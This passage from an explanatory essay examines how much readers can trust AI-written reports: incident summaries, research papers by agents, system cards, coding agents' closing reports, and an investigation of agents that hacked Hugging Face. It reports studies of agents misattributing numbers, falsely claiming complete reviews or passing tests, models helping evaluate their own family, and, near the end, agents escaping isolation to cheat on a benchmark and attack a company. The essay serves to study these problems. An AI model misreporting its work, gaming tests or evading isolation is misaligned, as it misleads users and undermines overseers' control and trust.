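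The model might describe a connection between two systems that does not exist, or miss an interaction that helped cause the outage. Someone who does not know the details would find the account plausible. The engineers might miss the error too, because they never put the evidence together themselves, and people who use AI to save effort are unlikely to check its work carefully. Hochstein thinks this makes reports riskier than AI-written code, which people can test. An error in a report may also have no visible consequences for a long time, whereas engineers notice a wrong diagnosis during an outage when the fix fails.

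If he is right, AI drafting weakens the main safeguard in Kramer and colleagues' study, a reader who knew the incident. An engineer who didn't write the report may be little better than her manager at noticing a false explanation, even if she can open every log.

This argument has little direct evidence. One of Kramer's analysts valued writing summaries because it let them pause and confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed up every lead. Writing them also helped the analyst remember the case weeks later. This is one person's account, but it closely matches Adams's view that police officers remember a report better if they wrote it.

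The usual argument for AI drafting is that it relieves people of a chore and frees them for analysis. Google makes this argument and reports that AI cut the time needed to draft a summary by 51%, in a sample of 300. But Google didn't measure what responders did with the time saved, so the figure doesn't show that they did more analysis. Kramer and colleagues measured a much smaller saving of about 19%, which was not statistically significant. Their figure may be lower because their analysts had to read an unfamiliar ticket first.

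Security practitioners tend to find writing incident reports tedious. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from security teams at 17 organisations. One engineer said that reports vary in quality because analysts don't enjoy writing them, and another's team now uses AI to write report text in production. The practitioners generally considered reporting a suitable job for AI but did not yet trust it to analyse incidents. Hochstein's argument implies that reporting and analysis are harder to separate than that, though an analyst who rushes through a template at the end of a shift probably isn't learning much from it.

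Automating the collection of evidence has better support. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security team, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They found that judging whether an alert was a real attack took only a small part of the time. Analysts spent much of the rest copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results. The researchers built an AI assistant that gathered the evidence and drafted a report, and left the decision to the analyst.

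Other analysts used the assistant for the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. Banstola and colleagues attribute this largely to how easy the output was to verify. But the figure measures reliance, and high reliance is good only if the output was accurate and the analysts verified it. The researchers also estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time, but they compared measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took. Police officers' estimates of this kind were much more optimistic than the results of the Manchester trial.

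Hochstein does not object to using AI to gather data. *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?*, a post by the software company incident.io, takes a similar position. It recommends automating the collection of facts but leaving the conclusions to people who can defend them, even though the company sells incident software and has an interest in automation. On this view, the university's assistant could safely look up an address, but having it draft the explanation would be harder to justify.

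How much of a report an AI should draft probably depends on the incident. An engineer would learn little from writing about a coin-mining alert with a familiar cause, and coin mining was one of the two incident types where Gemini's summaries did as well as human ones. The case for making an engineer write the explanation is much stronger for an outage that involved several systems and surprised everyone. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning engineers to write a report or edit an AI draft, then asking both groups a week later to find a false cause planted in an account of the same outage.

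## AI-written summaries of research and model evaluations

A summary of test results can mislead even when every number in it is real. Suppose a company tests whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests and gets these results:

| Kind of request | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 500 | 98% |
| End of a long conversation | 50 | 70% |

A model might write that the chatbot refused 98% of harmful requests in long conversations, when that figure covers only single messages. It might give the 98% without mentioning that limit, or write that the chatbot refuses harmful requests, which generalizes from 550 prompts to every possible prompt. A summary can also mislead when its arithmetic is correct. The chatbot refused 525 of the 550 requests, so "over 95% refused" is true, but the figure is that high mainly because the company sent ten times as many single messages as long conversations.

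A manager with only the summary could not detect any of this. An engineer with the table could if she checked it carefully, but a hurried check might make her more confident in a false sentence, because she would find "98%" in the table if she searched for it.

### Overgeneralised summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared models' summaries of research abstracts and articles with the original texts and with digests by experts, and found that the models tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) points out that they did not measure readers' trust. Still, readers could easily mistake an overstated result for a faithful one. The paper also cites research on medical evidence by Tang and colleagues, in which models sometimes overstated results and sometimes made them ambiguous.

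Summarising probably encourages overly broad claims, because the words that limit a claim are easy to cut and the shorter sentence reads better. A reader who knows that no single trial could support a statement as broad as "the drug reduces pain" can suspect that something was left out, but she still can't tell whether the trial had 40 patients or 4,000.

These findings are about older models, so they don't give an error rate for current ones. Some recent evidence comes from a different task, in which AI agents ran experiments and wrote papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the papers failed criteria that compared the written method with the code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed none of these criteria, while six of the nine agents failed between 56% and 84% of them. Because the agents differed so much, a result for one model is a poor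 guide to another.

### Misattributed numbers in agents' papers

The papers came from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, which gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. GPT-6 Astra also judged the 135 papers. It read each one along with the agent's code, logs and result files, and passed only 21 for research integrity.

Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine. The failure rate was 38% on criteria for whether numbers traced back to recorded results, and about 1% on criteria for outright cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code.

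To find out what was wrong with the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 of them from 18 papers. An annotator saw each number in its sentence or table, with the three best matches from the agent's files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the thing the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
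| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 had the wrong source. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimated that share at 81%. In one case, the paper attributed the baseline's score of 0.9992 to the proposed method. In another, a figure described as the average of three runs came from only one.

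The sample deliberately included many numbers that a program had already matched to a source, so the table understates how common unsupported numbers were. The paper's weighted figures imply that about a quarter to a third of the numbers lacked proper support. These estimates come from a few papers and exclude whole numbers, so they would miss a wrong count such as "ten runs".

A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94% of them. Both annotators were among the paper's authors. The first changed four labels after a review with an AI assistant showed that they broke the written rules. The second had already chosen the revised label in all four cases, so the corrections look sound.

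Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers and seldom invent them. The 81% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something. The researchers tested this by changing the last digits of reported numbers to create deliberately wrong values. About 87% of these values still appeared somewhere in the files, and 72% did after the researchers excluded bulk data. Even if agents had invented every unsupported number, annotators could have found most of them somewhere in the files and marked them "wrong source".

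Some of the examples could well be coincidences. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Others, such as the baseline's 0.9992, look much more like real mix-ups. The study reports a few matches with unrelated lines but doesn't count how many numbers fit each pattern. A "not found" result also doesn't prove that a number was invented, since an agent could have calculated it and never saved it.

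Searching the files for a number is almost useless as a check, because a simple search found 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the files even though they were unsupported. To decide whether to believe a number, the reader has to find out which experiment produced it.

### Checking where a number came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that makes this check without using a language model. For each number, it finds matching values in the result files and compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each value. The score is:

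score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Here C is the set of key words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words attached to the value in the files. The numerator counts the words they share, and |C ∪ E| counts the distinct words across both sets. If C has eight words, E has four and they share two, the score is 2 / √(10 × 8), or about 0.22. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of ten nearby decoys.

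In the labelled sample, the program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. But 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified (63%) were traceable too. A reader who tried to avoid overtrust by treating every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong about most of them.

The researchers also gave the annotators' evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. In the part of the sample that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers accepted by both the model and the program were traceable.

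One agent's results show how a partial check can mislead. GPT-6 Astra gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high marks for integrity, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% and 76% for OpenAI's two agents. Only two or three of Astra's criteria per paper concerned numbers, and those mostly covered headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly but that much of the rest was hard to trace. They treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of that agent's numbers to test it.

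If they are right, checking the main result would be a poor guide to the rest of a paper. The earlier example with Bayes' rule showed that three correct details can justify much more confidence in a report, but it assumed that the reader picked them at random. The headline figure is the number an author is most likely to have checked already.

### How expert readers judge abstracts

Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with machine learning experience to judge abstracts from the field. More than 80% held a doctorate or were working towards one, and all had used language models. The researchers chose 150 papers from 2019 to 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and prepared three abstracts for each. One was the original, written by the paper's human authors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the second from the full paper and produced the third by editing the original.

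Each participant evaluated the abstracts of three papers and saw only the titles and abstracts. The researchers told about half the participants which kind of abstract they were reading and asked the others to guess.

| Actual kind | Guessed AI-written | Guessed human-written | Guessed AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Human-written | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| AI-edited | 4 | 11 | 18 |

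Readers with expertise in machine learning identified the writer correctly 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They took 20 of the 33 AI-written abstracts for human work and recognised only three. Their expertise did not help them identify the writer, just as long experience did not help the police supervisors in Adams and colleagues' study.

Akpinar and colleagues also report that participants suspected AI involvement in every kind of abstract, with ratings significantly above the middle of the scale. That seems to be a mistake, because the scale ran from 0 to 4 and the average ratings were between 1.30 and 1.79, all below the midpoint of 2. This makes the evidence for a general suspicion of AI doubtful.

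Participants then rated statements about each abstract from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the estimated average trust scores, which combine ratings of statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" with ratings of others about the quality of the research.

| Kind of abstract | Participants who had to guess | Participants who knew |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |
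| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The researchers conclude that disclosure raised trust in all three kinds of abstract, even the AI-written ones. Trust in those rose by 0.03 points on a four-point range, from 0.51 to 0.54. The researchers argue that only the higher score was significantly above neutral, but two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. The increases for human-written and AI-edited abstracts were larger, though the researchers report no direct test of those differences either.

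When participants saw all three versions of an abstract side by side, 55% of those who knew which was which chose the AI-edited one, while those who didn't know had no significant preference. Both groups read the same text, so the label probably accounts for much of the preference. According to the paper's abstract, readers rated AI-edited abstracts more favourably, but it omits that the clear preference appeared only when people knew which version they were reading. People also leave out conditions when they summarise research, so it is more useful to compare a model's error rate with a human author's.

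The effect of participants' beliefs about authorship is less certain. They gave clearly positive ratings for engagement and conciseness only to abstracts they believed a person had written. They rated the ones they believed to be AI-written as clear and comprehensive, and the paper found no significant difference in trust. But participants guessed "AI-written" only ten times, so the averages for those abstracts are very imprecise. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge. Readers may have assumed a person wrote an abstract because they liked it, rather than the other way around.

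One participant took the presence of numbers as a sign of human authorship, and another called an abstract untrustworthy because it had none. Numbers are a poor guide, since the agents' papers were full of numbers from other experiments.

The study can't show whether participants trusted the right abstracts, because nobody checked the abstracts against the papers for errors. Participants who had to guess trusted the AI-written abstracts nearly as much as the others, which was correct if those abstracts were just as accurate, but too much if they were less accurate. The model is small and old by 2026 standards, which makes the experts' failure to recognise its writing more striking, but the study provides little evidence about how accurate a current model's abstracts would be.

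### Models that help test their own family

AI developers publish reports called system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Most readers cannot see the test transcripts. The developer's staff can, but there may be far too many to read, so they often use other models to search, score or summarise them. This use of models does not mean that a model wrote the card, and readers should not assume that one did unless the developer says so.

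Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) that it used the model extensively to debug the software for testing that model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could use this role to influence how its own abilities are measured. It also warns that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

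Anthropic thinks the risk with Opus 4.6 was small because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But the model helped maintain the tests used to look for them, so the results are weaker evidence than independent tests would provide. The argument about training avoids this problem but covers only deliberate interference. A model with no bad intentions could still misread a results table and report the wrong number.

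Other Anthropic models also helped evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised transcripts from the newer model's training to look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well the newer model followed Anthropic's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 and another model, Claude Mythos Preview, acted as investigators in about 2,600 automated test sessions. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a nearly final draft of the system card to review, and it judged the draft mostly accurate and recommended three improvements.

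Of these uses, the training summaries are most like an AI-written incident report, and omissions in them would be just as hard to notice. If a summary left out the one step where the model looked for a way to cheat, staff could open the transcript but would have no reason to open that one rather than another.

Critics object to how much of this work Anthropic gives to its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and cites a similar concern from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. His claim about "most" of the card is hard to verify, since the card also draws on outside testers, a trial with experts and a survey of 16 employees. But Anthropic's own account makes clear that models did a substantial part of the work.

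Other critics argue more specifically that models from one family share much of their training and tend to reason alike, so Opus 4.7's approval of Opus 4.8 may show only that they make the same assumptions. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the transcripts that contain a problem. If their misses are independent, together they will miss 1%. If they always miss the same transcripts, together they will still miss 10%, so the second model will catch no additional problems, even though its agreement can make readers more confident.

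Anthropic accepts that scores from Opus 4.7 may reflect that model's biases. It responds partly by citing tests for self-preference, which measure whether a model scores a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

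These results are good evidence that the label "Claude" has little effect on the stronger models' scores. They don't address the argument about shared assumptions, because a judge could ignore the label and still miss a problem that its whole model family tends to miss. Tests by outsiders address that argument better. The UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, both examined Opus 4.8, though over a narrower range of situations than Anthropic did.

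A judge from another company is a partial remedy, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried one. They had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the agents' papers using GPT-6 Astra's instructions and criteria. The table shows the percentage of integrity criteria that papers failed. (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.)

| Developer of the agent | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
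|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient overall and passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The sample is too small to confirm or rule out a bias towards Anthropic's agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards them in percentage points, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant, and in relative terms the failure rate fell slightly more for OpenAI's agents (by 63%) than for Anthropic's (by 51%).

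GPT-6 Astra preferred OpenAI's agents, but favouritism can't fully explain their high marks. Claude Opus 5.5 also ranked them first, as did the number-tracing program, which uses no language model and so can't be biased towards related models.

The comparison also partly supports the critics. Each judge's repeated grades of the same paper matched on at least 93% of the criteria, but the two judges' grades matched each other on only 82%. Repeating a test with the same model can therefore make a verdict look more certain than it is. The judges ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain some of the disagreement, and nobody established which judge was right more often.

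None of these works measured how far readers trust an AI-written summary of tests on an AI system. Akpinar and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used research abstracts and did not check their accuracy. A developer could learn something about its own staff's trust by having them read a random sample of transcripts whose summaries raised no concern. If 300 such transcripts contained no problem, the developer could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of all transcripts with such summaries contain one. To check for behaviour that occurs in one session out of a thousand, the staff would need to read about 3,000 transcripts.

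## Coding agents' reports on their own work

When a developer asks a coding agent for a fix, the agent searches files, edits code and runs commands, sometimes taking hundreds of actions. It then writes a short closing report on what it did, and the developer may read only that report before accepting the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median closing report made four claims.

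The software logs every command, so the developer can usually check what the agent did. But reading the whole log would take up much of the time the agent saved, so many developers choose to read only the report. Another agent may later pick up the task and rely on the same report, which lets an error in it spread without any person seeing it.

### How much of the work a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched the claims in each report to actions in the log. On average, reports included 9.4% of the actions. They also asked a language model to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, working from the report alone. Its lists scored 0.20 out of 1 against the log, which the researchers interpret as recovering about a fifth of the agent's activity.

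Both figures sound worse than they are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't cover more than 7% of them. "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as one action. The other score, called F1, combines the share of listed actions that are right with the share of real actions on the list. A reader who correctly listed four actions out of 59 would score:

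2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13

The results therefore show mainly that reports are much shorter than logs, as they should be. They can't show whether reports leave out important actions, because opening a file counts as much as deleting a database.

A sparse report was also only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where that happened left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than reports from other sessions.

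### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured whether the report fitted the plan better than the log:

index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R, P and L are the sequences of steps in the report, plan and log, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stop after the edit. If its report describes an edit and a test run, both steps fit the plan (2/2) and only one fits the log (1/2), so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

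Across the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as the agent's actions departed from the plan (a correlation of 0.55), even after the researchers controlled for sequence length. When agents departed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. A developer who had approved the plan would have little reason to question such a report, because it describes what she expected.

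Some of this correlation may come from the method. The researchers sorted plans and reports into action types by their wording, but sorted the log by the tools and commands used. If an agent planned to "check the tests", ran them and reported that it had "checked the tests", the wording might count as reading and the command as running. The agent would then be scored as departing from its plan, and its report as drifting back towards the plan, even though the agent did what it said. The researchers describe checking two other steps by hand, but not the sorting.

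One of those hand checks found that a language model was too lenient when it judged whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not match. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66 and a human coder accepted 36. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected only seven that the human accepted. One claim the human rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers rightly drew no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims. A company that used a similar model to vet reports might not notice how lenient it was.

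### False claims in ordinary sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used the same collection of sessions, SWE-chat. They picked 500 sessions at random, which yielded 435 usable reports, and compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

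For calibration, the share of claims that are unsupported matters more than the share of reports that contain one. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for a detection tool imply that 484 (21%) of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unsupported. A developer who was 95% confident in every claim would therefore overtrust these reports by more than 15 percentage points, about as much as Reader A in the first section's example.

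These rates are the closest thing to a base rate in this section, but SWE-chat contains public projects by developers who chose to share their logs, and 83% of its sessions used one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. Yang and colleagues say that the 37% figure describes only their sample, not the whole collection. The true share in the sample could be higher, because the other 63% includes reports whose only doubtful claims could not be settled.

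To learn what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers collected another 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 13% misreported an observation, such as the result of a check, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8% attributed real evidence to the wrong thing. (A few claims belonged to more than one type.) As with the known errors in police drafts, the sample includes only errors that someone caught, so it can't be used to estimate a base rate.

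### A healthy service running the old code

In one of these cases, an agent wrote a fix, pushed it to the project's shared code and reported that production, the live version of the service, was "deployed and healthy". The fix, the push and the health check were all real, but the health check's result listed an earlier version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

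The true parts of this report make the false part easier to believe. Pushing code is a normal step towards releasing it, and one would expect a healthy service after a successful release. A developer who opened the health check to verify the report would have found a healthy result, and might have become more confident in the false claim.

The old version would have passed the check whether or not the new one had started, so the pass was no evidence of a release and should not have changed the developer's confidence. The check's output also named a version, which would have nearly settled whether the new one had been released, but a reader who saw only "deployed and healthy" would not have known to look for it.

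As discussed earlier, a model can easily invent details, but this agent attached a real result to the wrong version, much as the research agents attached real numbers to the wrong experiments. The developer questioned the claim, as did every user in this part of the study, so the case shows how a report can mislead readers but not how often that happens.

Other agents similarly claimed more than their results supported. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the work to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have described the test accurately and added that nobody had yet tried the plug-in in the real program.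 Readers would then have known that the test had succeeded and what they still needed to check.

### Detecting false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log. Its instructions draw on the types of error they had found. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

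| Result | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

About 97% of the claims FaithDetector didn't flag were supported, compared with 79% of all claims. That is a large improvement for a developer who can't read the log. The simple request, which is closer to what most developers would try, missed 40% of the unsupported claims. In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button, and only FaithDetector flagged the error.

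The tool can be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent never checked that the file existed, although the command normally creates it. The tool might also be less accurate on sessions from other collections, since the researchers developed and tested it on only one. They acknowledge that their labels may share some of its mistakes.

### Claims to have reviewed every file

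In the SWE-chat studies, the tasks varied and researchers had to reconstruct what each agent should have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) set the tasks themselves. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing 100 files of a billing service for security risks, and ran each job 20 times per model. The files fit within each model's context window, and the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

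A program counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file had reached the model. Even by this generous standard, 68% of reviews were incomplete. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether the report on each incomplete review admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows what share of the reports that didn't admit a gap came from complete reviews.

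| Model | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review | Complete, if no gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 20% |
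| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0% |
| Four open-weight models | 39% | 15% | 8% | 38% | 46% |
| All 1,140 runs | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 37% |

If one of these reports mentioned no gap, a manager might reasonably assume that the agent had looked at everything, but she would have been wrong 63% of the time.

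The models failed in different ways. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit overclaims but left the most gaps unmentioned, so its reports were no safer to rely on. Claude Opus 5 almost always made a statement about coverage, but the statement was often false. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, so its figures come from only 40 runs. Most of the companies' models ran in their own developers' software, which may account for some of the differences.

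Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read from every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (77%), so false claims probably don't cause agents to miss defects. But an admitted gap, unlike a false claim, gives the reader a reason to keep looking.

A model could also misreport a file it had read. The researchers gave a model a file containing a faulty mathematical proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The argument in the report was therefore valid, and even a mathematician would have had to open the file to find the error.

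In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take on parts of a job. Among incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports (those that hid or denied the gap) rose from 81% without subagents to 94% with them. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But subagents also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, so misleading reports fell from 46% to 31% of the total. The share of the total matters more to a reader, who can't tell in advance which reviews are incomplete. Among reports that admitted no gap, the share that described complete reviews rose from 48% to 69%.

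The researchers designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. None of these percentages is therefore a base rate for everyday work. The 36% rate of false claims is close to Yang and colleagues' 37%, but the two figures measure different things.

### What AI developers measure

Developers have started to publish their own measurements. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding sessions. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

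Coding agents reportedly summarise their work much more honestly than before. Digital Applied (2026), a third-party review of the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz also concludes from Anthropic's card that honesty improved, especially in agents' work. He suspects that Anthropic removed some training that had encouraged dishonesty, and that this made the model somewhat easier to manipulate with hostile instructions.

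Fable 5 did much worse in Smyth and colleagues' test, where it falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of runs. Both results could be right. In Anthropic's test, the session the model has to summarise contains the evidence of failure. In a long review, a file the agent never opened leaves no error message, so the agent has to work out what is missing. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, models have become better at admitting failures they can see than at noticing work they skipped. A manager who took 4.6% as the chance of a false claim in any Fable 5 report would be badly overconfident.

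OpenAI has tried to fix this problem through training. Smyth and colleagues recount that the company blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. This does not prove that the training failed, since there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. The training may have taught the models to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they have done only part of a possible one.

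Anthropic's more recent tests may cover more of this ground. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company reports that it extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

### What readers notice

Evidence about the people who read these reports is much thinner. Most of it comes from complaints, surveys and small interview studies. None of the four main studies in this section asked developers how confident they were in particular claims.

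For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures. Of these, 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that misreported their own actions. That figure is a share of complaints, not of agents' reports, and Reddit counts are a poor guide to how common a failure is. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many of those users had experienced it.

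The survey participants also tended to rate more serious types of failure as less easy to notice (a correlation of −0.61), and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they were judging written scenarios, so the ratings don't show whether people would actually notice these failures. When asked what they would do about misreporting, many proposed checking the work themselves. One participant already routinely reviewed an agent's code changes instead of trusting its summary.

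Yang and colleagues tracked what happened after users challenged a false claim. Resolving the problem took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent activity, though a few cases took far longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The software had often failed as well, so the false report may not have been the main cause of their annoyance. The data don't include users who believed a false report and never found out, although their trust was the most misplaced.

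Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise a few studies that looked more directly at how people oversee agents. In interviews, 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. A study of four software engineers found that they paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the agent's output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three user studies and found that people struggled to verify an agent's work from basic logs of its actions. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, so such a tool could increase overtrust.

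## The Hugging Face investigation, where AI analysed the evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could hack software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began helping each other cheat on the test. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

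OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods. The report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

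The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. At one novel a day each, the three investigators would have needed about nine years to read that much, and would have finished only 18 novels in six days.

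They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these agents often managed others. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the analysts. The public can read only the 91 pages.

### How the AI analysts worked

The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as considering whether to warn a person about the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces, listed the relevant entries in each, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the best examples. The investigators read some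 of these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

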